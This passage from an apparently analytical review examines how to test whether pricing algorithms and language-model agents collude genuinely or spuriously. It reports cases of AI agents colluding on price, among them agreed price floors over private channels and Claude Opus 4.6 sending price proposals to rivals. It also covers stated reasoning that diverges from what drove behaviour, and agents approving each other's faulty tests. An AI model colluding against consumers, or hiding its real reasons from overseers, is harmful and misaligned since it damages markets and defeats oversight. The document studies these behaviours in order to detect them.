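Calvano and colleagues (2023) compared random exploration with optimistic starting values in the same market that Asker and colleagues used, where identical products cost 1 to make. Programs without memory that explored at random almost always settled on a price of about 1.07, the lowest permitted price above cost, while those with optimistic starting values kept prices far above cost.

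The difference persisted when the programs had a one-period memory but a discount factor near zero. With random exploration and a high enough discount factor, programs with memory earned more than 80% of monopoly profit and punished forced price cuts. The optimistic programs did not punish when they had no memory or a discount factor near zero. Calvano and colleagues therefore regard the high prices as genuine collusion among the programs that punished and as spurious among those that did not.

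The result for patient programs is somewhat less secure because they may have explored too little. In 2020, the researchers considered an average of four random visits to each table entry barely enough for decent learning, and their preferred setting gave about 20. In the 2023 paper, the exploration rate fades a hundred times faster. A program without memory still tries each of its 15 prices at random about 170 times, which is ample. If the programs with 3,375 table entries used the same rate, they visited each entry at random only about 0.2 times on average. In that case, the evidence that they colluded comes mainly from their response to forced price cuts.

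Extra exploration can also destroy genuine collusion. To make the programs' strategies readable, den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, reduced the 2020 market to two prices, 1.473 and 1.925. Each program then has only 16 possible rules, and two of them can sustain the high price through punishment:

- Grim trigger charges the high price only if both sellers charged it last period. After a single cut, neither seller returns to it.
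- Win-stay-lose-shift charges the high price if both sellers charged the same price last period, whether high or low. After a cut, both charge the low price once and then return.

With a discount factor of 0.95, two grim-trigger sellers are in equilibrium only if they explore in less than about 52% of periods, and two win-stay-lose-shift sellers only if they explore in less than about 29%. Den Boer and colleagues fixed exploration at 10%, below both limits, and still found these rules much less often than when exploration faded. The speed of fading also mattered, as 55% of runs ended in one of the two collusive pairs when exploration faded slowly (β = 0.000001), but only 1% did when it faded quickly (β = 0.01). A price may therefore have been genuinely collusive even if it falls after a change in exploration.

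### Force one seller to cut its price

In the fourth test, the experimenter waits until the programs have settled, makes one of them cut its price for a single period, and then lets both follow their own rules again. If the rival retaliates, it lowers its own price and makes the cut unprofitable overall. If the rival was merely stuck, it keeps its price unchanged, and the seller that made the cut keeps its gain.

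In the 2020 experiment, the forced cut lost money in more than 95% of cases. When both programs had settled at 1.78, for example, the rival cut its price by about 13%, to roughly 1.54, whether the forced cut was large or small. Prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven periods, and the forced seller lost 3% to 4% of its discounted profit on average. Across learning settings, harsher punishments correlated with higher profits (0.76).

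After the experimenter forced one program to cut its price slightly, both programs went below that forced price. Calvano and colleagues argue that a punishment would overshoot in this way, whereas a system drifting back to its resting point would not. They also observe that the forced program often lowered its price as soon as it regained control, although its rival's last price was still high, and infer that it anticipated retaliation. The self-punishing programs weaken this inference, because they do the same when no retaliation is coming.

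Den Boer and colleagues object that two programs can produce the whole pattern without being in a collusive equilibrium, and they give an example from a two-price market.

| Prices last period | Seller A charges next | Seller B charges next |
|---|---|---|
| Both high | High | High |
| A low, B high | Low | Low |
| A high, B low | High | High |
| Both low | High | High |

If the experimenter forces A to cut its price, both sellers charge the low price in the next period and then return to the high one. A earns 0.368 and then 0.223, instead of 0.338 in each period, so the cut loses money for any discount factor above about 0.27. This response resembles a successful punishment, and it gives A a good reason to keep its price up. But A never responds to a cut by B, so B could charge the low price forever and earn 0.368 every period, which it has not learned to do.

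Forcing each seller in turn exposes the difference. The objection is also less damaging to the 2020 results than to the test in general. If the experimenter picked which seller to force without regard to its rule, about half of the forced cuts in one-sided pairs like this one would make money. Fewer than 5% of all forced cuts did, so at most about a tenth of the pairs could have been one-sided. Den Boer and colleagues also recommend testing permanent price changes, and counting how many individual runs meet a stated definition of punishment instead of relying on averages.

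Epivent and Lambin's 2022 paper on reward-punishment schemes raised a different problem, which is that the programs punish price rises as well as cuts. A seller has no obvious reason to punish a rival for raising its price, since the rise sends the seller more customers. Calvano and colleagues reply that grim trigger also punishes a rise, so the collusion can still be genuine, but they admit that the behaviour is puzzling. Their map of one pair's behaviour suggests an explanation. From any unfamiliar combination of prices, the two programs first moved to low prices and then climbed back to their usual ones. After a small cut, such a reset would also push prices down further than the cut itself. It deters cuts whether or not the programs distinguish a cut from any other disturbance, so it can sustain a high price without being aimed at cheating.

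Programs have learned similar punishments in other markets. Werner (2025), in *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, used a market with six whole-number prices, which made the programs' rules easy to interpret. The most successful programs had learned win-stay-lose-shift. Klein (2018), in *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, had two sellers take turns setting prices. When only a few prices were allowed, the sellers often reached equilibria sustained by punishment.

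When Klein's programs had more permitted prices to choose from, they more often settled into cycles. They undercut each other step by step until one raised its price sharply and the other followed. These cycles kept the average price above the competitive level but were generally not an equilibrium. Because one cut normally follows another in such a cycle, an experimenter who forces a cut has to compare the prices that follow with those the cycle would have produced anyway.

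### Compute the best response to a frozen rival

Once the experimenter freezes one program's pricing rule, the other program faces an ordinary single-agent problem. Solving it gives the true long-run value of every price in every state and shows how much more that program could earn. The possible gain should be small if retaliation sustains the high price, and large if the program has missed a lasting opportunity.

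At the main setting of the 2020 experiment, the programs fell short of the best available profit by 0.2% on average. The average shortfall did not exceed 1.2% at any of the 10,000 settings. It was larger, at 1.8%, in states that the programs seldom visited.

Den Boer and colleagues point out that a small shortfall shows only that the programs are close to an equilibrium, which need not be collusive. Two sellers at the competitive price would have a small shortfall too. A small shortfall is much more informative when the price is high. If two sellers charged 1.80 and neither would react to a cut, each would be missing about 10% of the profit it could earn. A shortfall of 0.2% at that price is possible only if a cut leads to lower profits later. The calculation assumes that the seller chooses well after the cut, which excludes self-punishment, so the lower profits must come from the rival's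 reaction.

The percentages refer to profit over the whole discounted future, so a seller at 1.80 that missed a chance to gain 11% in one period, with no later punishment, would lose only about 0.6% at δ = 0.95. A shortfall below 1% therefore rules out a completely passive rival, but not one whose punishment is slightly too weak to deter a single price cut.

The results were less favourable in the two-price market. In a representative set of 1,000 runs, 41% ended with both programs using win-stay-lose-shift, 2% with grim trigger and 4% with permanent low prices. The remaining 53% ended in pairs of rules that were not equilibria. Both sellers charged the high price about 75% of the time, so the collusive equilibria accounted for only part of the high prices. Den Boer and colleagues argue that the forced price cuts in the 2020 experiment do not establish what the proportions were with 15 prices,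 though they do not claim that the proportions were the same as with two.

### Retrain one program alone

The last test substitutes for the exact calculation when a program is too large to solve. The experimenter keeps one program's rule fixed, resets the other's exploration and lets it learn again. If the fixed program punishes price cuts effectively, the retrained one should return to a high price and earn about the same as before. If the fixed program is passive, the retrained one should find the profitable cut.

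Courthoud proposed retraining as a test for collusion, but he interprets the result the opposite way, taking a gain from retraining as a sign of collusion. He argues that a program that can learn a punishment scheme can also learn to exploit one. His retrained programs earned more than before, whether they remembered only their own prices or could see their rival's. A program retrained against a rival fixed at the competitive price found no better strategy.

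Courthoud's comparison distinguishes high prices from competitive ones, but not genuine from spurious collusion. A seller stuck at 1.80 opposite a passive rival would also gain from retraining, because it would learn to cut its price to 1.61. By the best-response standard, any large gain from retraining means that the original program had optimised poorly. The 2020 programs had almost nothing to gain, so Courthoud's had presumably learned less well. This may be because he gave them five permitted prices and made the market more competitive.

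A second round of retraining, against a rival that never responds to price cuts, could distinguish genuine collusion from spurious collusion. Such a rival makes a lasting change to the effects of a price cut, and Kenton and colleagues use this kind of change to identify agents.

Retraining in a live market is expensive, and competitors would have to stop learning during it. Courthoud therefore also tried a version that uses only one firm's records. Because a program tests prices at random, its records show how profits and prices changed after each choice. He calculated a new pricing rule from the most recent example of each choice. The new rules were more competitive if the programs had been charging high prices. But for programs that could see their rival's prices, the new rules did not earn significantly more, probably because they fitted random noise in the data too closely.

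### High prices without memory

Lambin (2024), in *Less than meets the eye*, disputes the whole interpretation of the 2020 experiment. He repeated it and found high prices even when the programs had no memory. In his account, each program first estimates the value of each price while its rival is also experimenting. These estimates persist when both programs experiment less, and the programs then fail to find profitable price cuts. He thinks the apparent punishments are a by-product of the same learning process and do not help keep prices high.

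This seems to contradict the 2023 paper, in which programs without memory priced at about 1.07, but the two markets differ in a way that matters for Lambin's mechanism. The table shows what happens if both sellers start from the best price against a rival that chooses at random.

| | Logit market (2020) | Identical products (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Best price against a random rival | 1.58 | 1.59 |
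| Profit if both sellers charge it | 0.266 | 0.293 |
| Highest profit from undercutting | 0.270 | 0.500 |
| Gain from undercutting | 1.4% | 71% |

The programs start with nearly the same misjudgement in both markets. With identical products, a small price cut wins every customer, so the misjudgement is easy to correct. In the logit market, the cut gains so little that ordinary variation in the rival's price can hide the gain. If both sellers stayed at 1.58, their index would be about 0.38. Lambin's result and the price of 1.07 can therefore both be right.

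Lambin's replication disagrees with the memoryless runs in the 2020 paper, which ended with an index only slightly above 0.12. Both used the same logit market, which leaves the learning settings as the explanation, particularly how long a program keeps testing prices after its rival has settled down. At the 2020 paper's main exploration rate, a program without memory would try each price at random more than 16,000 times, though many of those trials would happen while the rival was still experimenting. Running memoryless programs in the logit market under both sets of settings would resolve the disagreement.

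Even if Lambin is right about programs without memory, programs with memory may still depend on retaliation. Simultaneous experiments could raise prices, and the rival's reactions could then keep them high. The small shortfalls in the best-response test support this second step for the 2020 programs, because sellers with passive rivals would have had far more to gain.

### Whether the programs learn fast enough to matter

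The other main objection is that the programs take too long to settle. Den Boer and colleagues calculate that, with a discount factor of 0.95, a firm's earnings after the first 165 periods add less than 0.1% to the value of its profits. The programs need at least 400,000 periods to settle, or about 1,100 years if they change prices daily. A discount factor closer to 1 makes later profits matter more, but in the two-price market the share of collusive equilibria then falls towards zero.

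During the first 165 periods, the programs choose almost entirely at random. Their profit index is still about 0.50, because most prices on their list are above the competitive one. If the list were centred on the competitive price, random choices would earn over a fifth less than competitive pricing. High profits early in a simulation are therefore weak evidence of what the programs have learned.

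Calvano and colleagues acknowledge that speed is a problem but point out that the programs start raising their prices long before they settle. They also suggest that firms could train programs before using them. To test this, they paired trained programs with new partners and switched off random exploration. The average index fell from 0.85 to about 0.20, so most of the coordination had been specific to the original pair. The index then recovered most of this loss in less than a tenth of the original training time. Den Boer and colleagues reply that a firm cannot learn its customers' real demand in a simulation.

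Faster methods may be a better answer. Calvano and colleagues cite work by Frick on programs that both learn a pricing rule directly and estimate its value. These programs learned to collude much faster than Q-learning programs did.

Firms may also have no reason to choose Q-learning. Den Boer and colleagues ran it against Exp3, a standard method that chooses a price more often if it has earned high profits. At a discount factor of 0.9999, two Q-learning programs each captured 49% of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit, measured by discounted profit over the whole run. A firm that switched to Exp3 captured 62%, and its rival's share fell to 26%. The later journal version of *Artificial Collusion* adds that the firms must use the same program with the same settings and start at the same time, which suggests that they would need an explicit agreement.

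These objections weaken the case that simple Q-learning threatens real markets, but they don't settle whether the trained programs are strategic. A program can learn a strategy that depends on its rival's reactions even if learning it takes impractically long.

### Prices in real markets

Researchers who study real markets seldom have access to the pricing programs. Assad and co-authors identified when German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms and measured how their margins changed. Werner reports that, in markets with two or three stations, margins rose once competing stations had both adopted an algorithm. Friedrich and colleagues put the increase after adoption at 38%. Musolff's *Algorithmic Pricing Facilitates Tacit Collusion* (2022) examined Amazon's marketplace, where many independent sellers use repricing software. Calvano and colleagues cite the petrol station and Amazon studies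 as evidence that algorithms may raise prices, but note that researchers typically cannot identify the mechanism from such studies.

The petrol result is consistent with retaliation, which needs at least two responsive sellers, but also with similar programs whose price tests coincide. Klein's review of earlier research describes other possibilities. Programs that ignore competitors when they estimate demand can underestimate how readily customers switch. Firms that change prices at different speeds can settle into a leader-follower pattern with higher prices. The petrol companies' programs are proprietary, so researchers cannot remove their memory or compute what each would do after a price cut.

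Many repricing tools on Amazon do not learn. According to Werner, a manager writes rules for how the price should respond to market changes. If such a rule contains retaliation, a person may have put it there, and reading the rule would reveal more than any test of learning.

Calvano and colleagues suggest that competition authorities could demand programs they suspect of collusion and test them in a simulated copy of the industry. But the result with new partners shows that a program that colludes with its usual rival may compete against a stand-in, so the authority would need the programs of all the main sellers.

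| Test | If retaliation keeps the price high | If the seller has overlooked a cut | Known misleading result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train without memory | The price falls to near the competitive level | The price can stay high | Programs that remember only their own prices punish themselves |
| Set the discount factor near zero | The price falls | The price can stay high | Profits rise slightly at very low discount factors, because the speed of learning changes |
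| Add random exploration that later fades | The price survives | The price falls | Constant exploration, or exploration that fades too fast, also prevents genuine collusion |
| Force a price cut | The rival cuts too, and the forced seller loses overall | The rival does not react, and the cut pays | A one-sided pair passes if the experimenter forces only one seller |
| Compute the best response to a frozen rival | The seller has almost nothing to gain | The seller has much to gain, about 10% at a price of 1.80 | Competitive sellers also have little to gain |
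| Retrain one program alone | It returns to a high price and earns about the same | It cuts its price and earns more | A gain can look like proof of collusion when it shows poor optimisation |

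## Testing language-model agents in markets

The Q-learning programs in the 2020 experiment needed at least 400,000 periods to settle on their prices. Language models often settle within a few dozen, because they have already learned about markets and price wars from text. This prior knowledge also makes it harder to tell why a price is high. Unlike a Q-learning program, a language model may avoid price cuts because of something it read in training, even if no rival in its current market has ever punished one.

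Unlike an agent built on a table of numbers, a language model behaves differently depending on the wording of its prompt, the text it receives each time it chooses a price. A tester can therefore change its patience or memory by editing that text. The model also writes out reasons for its prices.

### Two copies of GPT-4

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4 into the logit market of the 2020 experiment. Each copy set one firm's price for 300 periods. The researchers prompted it to maximise long-run profit and gave it the cost per unit, a price above which no customer would buy, the notes it had written for itself in the previous period, and up to 100 periods of market history, including the rival's prices. They did not reveal the demand formula or that the rival was a program, and the sellers could communicate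 only through their prices.

The researchers first checked that the model could set prices well without a rival. Of the five models they tried in December 2023 and January 2024, only GPT-4 found the monopoly price in every run. A high price in the two-seller market is therefore less likely to come from an inability to optimise, though setting a price is harder when a rival keeps changing its own.

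In the two-seller market, GPT-4 reached prices and profits above competitive levels with both prompts the researchers tried, in 21 runs each. They repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, using one of the prompts. Over the last 50 periods, the average price was 1.79, between the competitive price of 1.47 and the monopoly price of 1.92. The average profit gives a profit-gain index of only about 0.43, whereas the index would be 0.89 if both sellers charged 1.79 throughout. Prices must therefore have varied widely between runs or between sellers, so not every pair can have coordinated well.

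### Change the wording

The two GPT-4 prompts differed by a few lines. The first told the agent to explore different strategies but avoid actions that undermine profitability. The second encouraged risky experiments and added that pricing below a competitor typically leads to more sales. With the first prompt, profits came close to the monopoly level, and prices sometimes exceeded the monopoly price. With the second, the average price was 1.69 and the index was about 0.55.

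The reminder did not give the agent information it lacked. In September 2025, Fish and colleagues gave an agent the profit-focused prompt and asked whether pricing below a competitor typically sells more. The agent answered yes in all 20 trials.

Prompt wording also affected earnings in a repeated auction they ran in March 2024. Two GPT-4 bidders valued an item equally, and the higher bidder won and paid its own bid. Bidders earned an average of 11.5% of the item's value when their prompt mentioned that lower bids mean lower payments, and 0.6% when it mentioned that higher bids win more often.

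Both versions of each prompt set the same objective, so a fall in price after a rewording does not show what had kept the price high. Changing a fact about the rival would be more informative. For example, the tester could replace the rival with a script that always charges 1.80 and tell the agent about the change. An agent that had kept its price high to avoid a response from the rival would then have a reason to cut to 1.61.

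### Change what the agent remembers and sees

Erasing an agent's notes, like training a Q-learning program without memory, may change its prices by making it worse at pricing rather than by removing its ability to retaliate. In 2024, Fish and colleagues erased all the notes of a GPT-4 monopolist, which had no rival to retaliate against, and it reached the monopoly price in 6 of 12 runs instead of all 12.

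A tester can instead hide the rival's prices, which makes a price cut hard to recognise. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) tried this in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open model that writes out its reasoning. They ran each condition ten times in the two-seller logit market. Prices settled at an average of 1.80 when both sellers saw each other's past prices, and 1.58 when one of them saw only its own prices, sales and profits.

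In a typical run, the seller that could not see its rival's prices charged 1.60 and stayed there, while the better-informed seller tried lower prices and settled at 1.55. The best response to 1.60 is about 1.53, so the better-informed seller behaved much as a local optimiser would against a rival whose price no longer changes, and no threat is needed to explain the prices. Hiding each seller's prices from the other would match the memory test more closely.

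*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of deploying a model in a market where the cheaper seller takes every customer. In one, the agent read the raw history, including the rival's prices, and named a price every period. In the other, it read a summary of its own profits every 25 periods and gave a probability for each permitted price, and software used those probabilities to draw the prices. Pairs of agents with the raw history could sustain high prices, while pairs with the summaries moved towards the competitive level.

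Bichler and colleagues used a simple search rule to reproduce the behaviour of the agents that were given summaries. The rule keeps much of its previous probabilities, gives more weight to recently profitable prices and tries only a few higher ones. It does not forecast a rival's reaction, so an agent that it describes well is acting as a local optimiser, even if the underlying model is sophisticated. The two deployments differ in several ways, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of seeing the rival's prices. The comparison does mean that an analyst should test an agent with the same history, output format and schedule that its owner uses.

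### Open a private channel

*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, August 2026) describes a pricing game in which three to eight agents had the same wholesale cost and each maximised its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. In round 1, one agent wrote that a price war "just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate who would serve which niche. By round 3, the agents had explicitly agreed on price floors.

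Agents also used messages to collude in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by the company Andon Labs in which language models run competing vending machines. The price proposals Claude Opus 4.6 sent to rivals in 2026 came from such a test. Fish and colleagues cite the company's results as a sign that collusion could be worse in real markets than in their own experiment, where agents could not send messages. They think published antitrust cases and academic papers may contribute to a model's aversion to price wars, but add that researchers cannot yet trace it to particular training documents.

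An explicit agreement is strong evidence that the agents were trying to influence one another, and it meets the everyday definition of collusion. To show that the agreement also raised prices, a tester would have to run the same agents without the communication channel and compare the prices.

When Anthropic removed the direct channels between agents, the agents matched prices to the penny by reading a public listings board. Anthropic describes this as collusion too, but discusses it under "Failures from conformity", along with other cases of similar agents making the same choice. Whether the price matching was strategic is much less clear than in the version with private messages.

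Identical sellers also charge identical prices in a competitive equilibrium, and Anthropic gives no competitive price for comparison. Even if the matched price was high, similar models could have arrived at it without considering retaliation. Lee found an extreme case of such similarity in *Who Leads and Who Collects* (September 2026). In markets with four sellers, those using Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite opened at exactly 3.00 in all 220 openings, and those using Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 opened at exactly 2.50 in all 220. None of the sellers had yet seen a rival's price. Each model's opening price never varied, even though the providers' default settings include some randomness.

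Still, agents that read a board and move to the prices on it are responding to one another. A habit of matching every cut can also sustain a high price, as tit-for-tat does. Three changes to Anthropic's game would help separate these explanations:

- Hide the board. If the agents still charge the same price, their similarity is enough to explain the match.
- Show one agent a board with a false price on it. If it moves to that price, it is copying or responding to what it sees.
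- Make one seller cut its price and later raise it again. If the others follow it in both directions and the cut loses money overall, their responses can sustain a high price. To establish that the sellers hold back for this reason, the tester would also have to make the rivals stop responding.

Without such tests, the penny-matching result is evidence of similar behaviour, and perhaps of imitation, but not of a reward-punishment scheme.

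### Change the patience

Keppo and colleagues varied the sellers' patience by stating a discount factor of either 0.95 or 0 in the prompt. They ran the test with DeepSeek and, in five runs per condition, with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. Both sets of results are in the January 2026 version of their paper. The last column shows the profit-gain index that two sellers would reach if both charged the average price.

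| Model | Discount factors | Average price | Implied index |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 32B | 0.95 and 0.95 | 1.80 | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek 32B | 0.95 and 0 | 1.62 | 0.49 |
| DeepSeek 32B | 0 and 0 | 1.47 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.95 and 0.95 | 2.31 | 0.14 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.95 and 0 | 2.00 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 and 0 | 1.05 | −1.75 |

The fall in the DeepSeek prices is what we would expect if the threat of retaliation keeps them up. But threats cannot fully explain the mixed result, because one seller was patient and the other ignored the future. In a typical run, the patient seller charged 1.65 and the other charged 1.60, a little above its best response of 1.55. Both earned more than they would under competition. This resembles the earlier example of a seller that holds its price at 1.65 and lets its rival adapt.

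GPT-5-mini's prices move in the same direction but are hard to explain as profit maximisation. When both sellers were patient and charged 2.31, each would have earned 41% more if both had lowered their prices to the monopoly price. When both ignored the future and charged 1.05, either could have more than tripled its profit by charging 1.33. The model may have treated a high discount factor as a cue to price high and a low one as a cue to price low. Its price would then fall when the tester lowers the discount factor, even if retaliation had never kept the price high. A tester can check for this by setting the discount factor to 0 and pairing the agent with a rival whose price is fixed. An agent that has understood the instruction should move to its best response.

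Fish and colleagues found no effect on prices when they told both sellers that profit received sooner is always preferable to profit received later. The average price was 1.685 across 12 runs in March and April 2025, compared with 1.689 under the same prompt without this instruction. They take this as a sign that the high prices are robust, since they would expect perfectly rational agents to lower their prices. However, a discount factor of about 0.4 is enough to sustain even the monopoly price in this market, so a mild preference for early profit need not change a strategic agent's behaviour. The instruction also made the agents' plans 1.7 times as likely to mention price wars.

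### Mix the models

Lee also varied how alike the four sellers were, using four copies of one model, two copies each of two models, or four different models. He took the cheapest model from each of four providers, set each to its lowest reasoning level, and ran each of the 11 combinations 20 times for 200 periods. With four sellers, the competitive price in the logit market is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05.

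The table gives the results for markets with four copies of the same model, except in the last two columns, which cover all the markets the model took part in. The last column counts only undercuts after period 30.

| Model | Profit-gain index | Runs that settled | Periods in which its notes mention "price war" | Undercuts it answered with a cut next period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.79 | 19 of 20 | 4% | 18% |
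| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.72 | 19 of 20 | 26% | 22% |
| DeepSeek Flash | 0.24 | 14 of 20 | 53% | 31% |
| GPT-5 nano | −0.15 | 0 of 20 | 4% | 30% |

In 14 of GPT-5 nano's 20 runs, prices drifted to between 2.8 and 3.2, where few customers bought anything, so its negative index does not mean that its sellers competed hard.

If similarity were the main cause of high prices, mixing the models should have lowered them. The average index was 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Markets with two Gemini and two Claude sellers had the highest index, 0.92. Markets with one seller of each model had an index of 0.02, and half of those runs ended near the competitive level. The estimates for individual mixtures are uncertain because there were many comparisons and only 20 runs per combination.

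Lee attributes the pattern to where each model's price starts and when it stops changing. Gemini opens at the highest price, lowers it for about 30 periods and then rarely changes it. Claude also stops changing its price at about that time, so prices in a market with both settle at a high level. A seller can behave this way without anticipating anyone's reaction.

The model that keeps the price high also earns less than its partners. When two Gemini sellers faced two DeepSeek sellers, Gemini's prices averaged 1.85 and DeepSeek's 1.79. This small gap gave the DeepSeek sellers an index of 0.87 and the Gemini sellers 0.59. Lee compares this to price leadership, in which one firm sets a high price and others profit by pricing just below it. But the figures would be the same whether Gemini was leading strategically or had merely stopped adjusting its price.

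Keppo and colleagues report that differences between sellers usually weaken collusion, though replacing one 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with a 14-billion-parameter version barely changed the price. When they paired the language model with a Q-learning program, the two never settled, and prices ended at 1.51 when the program had stopped learning and 1.58 when it had not. The researchers suggest that the program could not interpret the language model's attempts to cooperate.

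Poor training could also explain the Q-learning program's response. Its exploration faded a thousand times faster than at the main setting of the 2020 experiment, so it made about 250 random choices in total instead of 250,000.

The competitive price used as a benchmark also depends on the number of sellers. Keppo and colleagues report average prices of 2.00 with three patient sellers, 1.63 with four and 1.51 with five. They compare all of these with 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, and conclude that five sellers price almost competitively. Under the same demand formula, the competitive price is about 1.37 with three sellers, 1.33 with four and 1.31 with five. The reported prices are therefore about 46%, 23% and 15% above competitive levels, which makes collusion look less fragile than Keppo and colleagues suggest.

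### Force a price cut

Forcing one seller to cut its price is easier with language models than with most real firms, because a tester can rewind a simulation to any period and change one thing. The tester should run the simulation from that point many times, since a model's output varies, and check that the agent's notes match the altered history. If the agent wrote in its notes that it planned to charge 1.80 but the history shows that it charged 1.61, it may react to the contradiction instead of to its rival.

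Fish and colleagues used resets to study the agents' notes, but relied on ordinary price movements to study how the sellers responded to each other. With the profit-focused prompt, a seller's price was about 0.10 lower when its rival's previous price was 1.00 lower, and about 48% of a seller's own price movement carried over into the next period. With the other prompt, the figures were 0.02 and 28%. The researchers consider this consistent with rewards and punishments that fade over several periods.

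The estimates are also consistent with simple local optimisation. In this market, a seller's best-response price falls by about 0.4 for each 1.00 fall in its rival's price. A local optimiser that always charged its best-response price would therefore react more strongly to its rival than these agents did.

The average response is also too weak to deter a price cut. Suppose a rival permanently cuts its price from 1.80 to 1.61. At the estimated rates, a seller with the profit-focused prompt would eventually lower its price to about 1.76. The rival would then earn 0.347 a period, up from 0.327 before the cut. But these estimates come mostly from ordinary price movements, and the agents might punish a large, deliberate cut more harshly. Researchers could settle this only by forcing an agent to make such a cut.

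Lee's data have the same limitation. After period 30, when a rival newly undercut a Claude seller, that seller lowered its own price in the next period only 18% of the time. If a seller cut its price and each of its three rivals responded independently at that rate, at least one would respond about 45% of the time. Yet if three sellers stay at the monopoly price of 2.05 and the fourth drops to 1.50, the fourth's profit rises from 0.20 to 0.34. On these figures, it seems more likely that prices stayed high because sellers failed to find a profitable cut than because the threat of retaliation deterred them.

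However, many of the undercuts were tiny. The Claude sellers lowered their prices in only 18% of the cases where a rival undercut them, but they ended up within two cents of that rival in 59%. So in at least 41% of cases, the undercut must have been no more than about two cents. A seller that ignores a two-cent undercut might still respond to a fifty-cent one.

### Compare stated reasons with behaviour

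Language models often mention in their notes how rivals might react. This is evidence, unavailable from a Q-learning table, that the agent considered a rival's reaction. But the notes may not reflect what determined the price. Lee cites research by Turpin and colleagues, who found that a model's stated reasoning can differ from the process that produced its answer, and he treats the agents' notes only as description.

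His results show why. Claude's notes rarely mentioned price wars, yet its markets had the highest index of any single-model markets. DeepSeek's notes mentioned them in more than half of all periods, and its sellers usually charged much less. In four of the 20 markets with only Gemini sellers, every seller kept its opening price of 3.00. Their notes described a stable cooperative equilibrium that no firm had an incentive to leave, although each firm was earning less than half of the competitive profit and could have earned far more by cutting its price.

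An agent's answers to direct questions are no more reliable. In October 2024, Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4, whether it would lead a seller into collusion if it helped set prices, and it answered that it would not.

In September and October 2024, Fish and colleagues tested whether notes influence prices by returning to early periods of their 42 GPT-4 runs. They replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, erased its other notes and let it choose a price again. Over 3,024 trials, prices were 0.039 higher on average than in the original runs. When the researchers inserted sentences about undercutting instead, prices were 0.038 lower on average over 4,032 trials. Erasing the other notes cannot explain both changes, because the researchers erased them in both tests and prices moved in opposite directions.

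So the text in an agent's notes affects its price, though the increase of 0.039 is less than a tenth of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. It is less clear which part of the text mattered. One of the inserted sentences began with an instruction to avoid drastic price drops, then mentioned a price war. An agent that just followed the instruction would have raised its price whatever it expected its rival to do.

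A stricter experiment would keep the instruction the same and vary the reason given for it. One version could tell the agent to avoid price drops because the rival would retaliate, and another could tell it to avoid them because frequent changes annoy customers. The tester could also insert only a prediction, such as whether the rival will match a price cut, and let the agent choose the price. If the price depends on the prediction, the expected reaction is influencing the agent's choice.

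Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. Fish and colleagues found that the inserted warning raised prices less under the profit-focused prompt (0.020) than under the other (0.058). They infer that agents with the profit-focused prompt were already inclined to avoid price wars, even when their notes did not mention them. If so, searching the notes for mentions of price wars would miss much of this behaviour. Truthful notes would not make the market competitive, since an agent can accurately report that it is keeping its price up to avoid a price war.

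Language models have beliefs from training, so they can also be wrong about their rivals in a way that Q-learning programs seldom are. Suppose two agents each keep their price at 1.80 because they expect the other to answer a cut with a price war, but neither would respond. Given its beliefs, each agent is acting strategically. Yet no reward-punishment scheme exists and a cut would be profitable, so the collusion is spurious, even though the agents describe a credible threat in their notes and state their reasons truthfully. An analyst who relied on the notes alone would call the collusion genuine, and forcing one agent to cut its price would reveal the mistake.

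## Diagnosing failures in teams and shared systems

Sellers in a market ought to compete, so an analyst can judge their prices against the competitive price. No such benchmark exists for agents designed to work as a team, or separately on a shared system. A bad result from these agents may mean only that they lacked the ability to do better. To find out, the analyst can do part of the agents' work for them, change their instructions or stop them from communicating, and see whether the result improves.

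### Five possible causes

Suppose several coding agents share a test suite, and one morning it stops working. At least five causes could produce this aggregate failure.

| Cause | How it might break the test suite | Observation that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of competence | An agent tries to repair a test and damages it | The agent still fails when it has everything it needs from the others |
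| Incompatible objectives | One agent has orders to make the suite fast, another to make it thorough | The trouble ends when the agents get compatible instructions |
| Identical choices | All the agents run the whole suite at the same moment and overload the machine | Agents with different models or histories do not fail together |
| Anticipatory conflict | An agent locks the files because it expects another to overwrite its work | The agent stops if it learns that the other will not interfere |
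| Collusion | Two agents agree to approve each other's faulty tests | The harm disappears when the two can no longer coordinate |

Incompetence, incompatible objectives and identical choices can all cause failures among pure local optimisers. Anticipatory conflict and collusion usually involve agents that act on what they expect others to do. These causes can also occur together. For example, incompatible instructions may start a dispute, and the agents' expectations of one another may then make it worse.

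Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, made an early attempt to classify such failures. His five types differ in how much an agent has to know about the others:

- Accidental steering needs no model of other agents. Agents push a system into a harmful state because at least one of them did not anticipate what the others would do to it.
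- Coordination failures, in which agents with compatible goals get in each other's way, do not need one either, and a better model might prevent them.
- Adversarial misalignment does need a model, because an opponent exploits the way its victim optimises. In a related example, the energy company Enron could plan maintenance to move electricity prices because it knew how the market's software set them.
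- Input spoofing and filtering means feeding the victim false or selected data, which requires some idea of how the victim will use it.
- Goal co-option requires less, since an opponent that can alter the victim's goal directly does not have to predict its choices.

The list has no place for collusion, because Manheim leaves out cases in which agents coordinate to manipulate a system.

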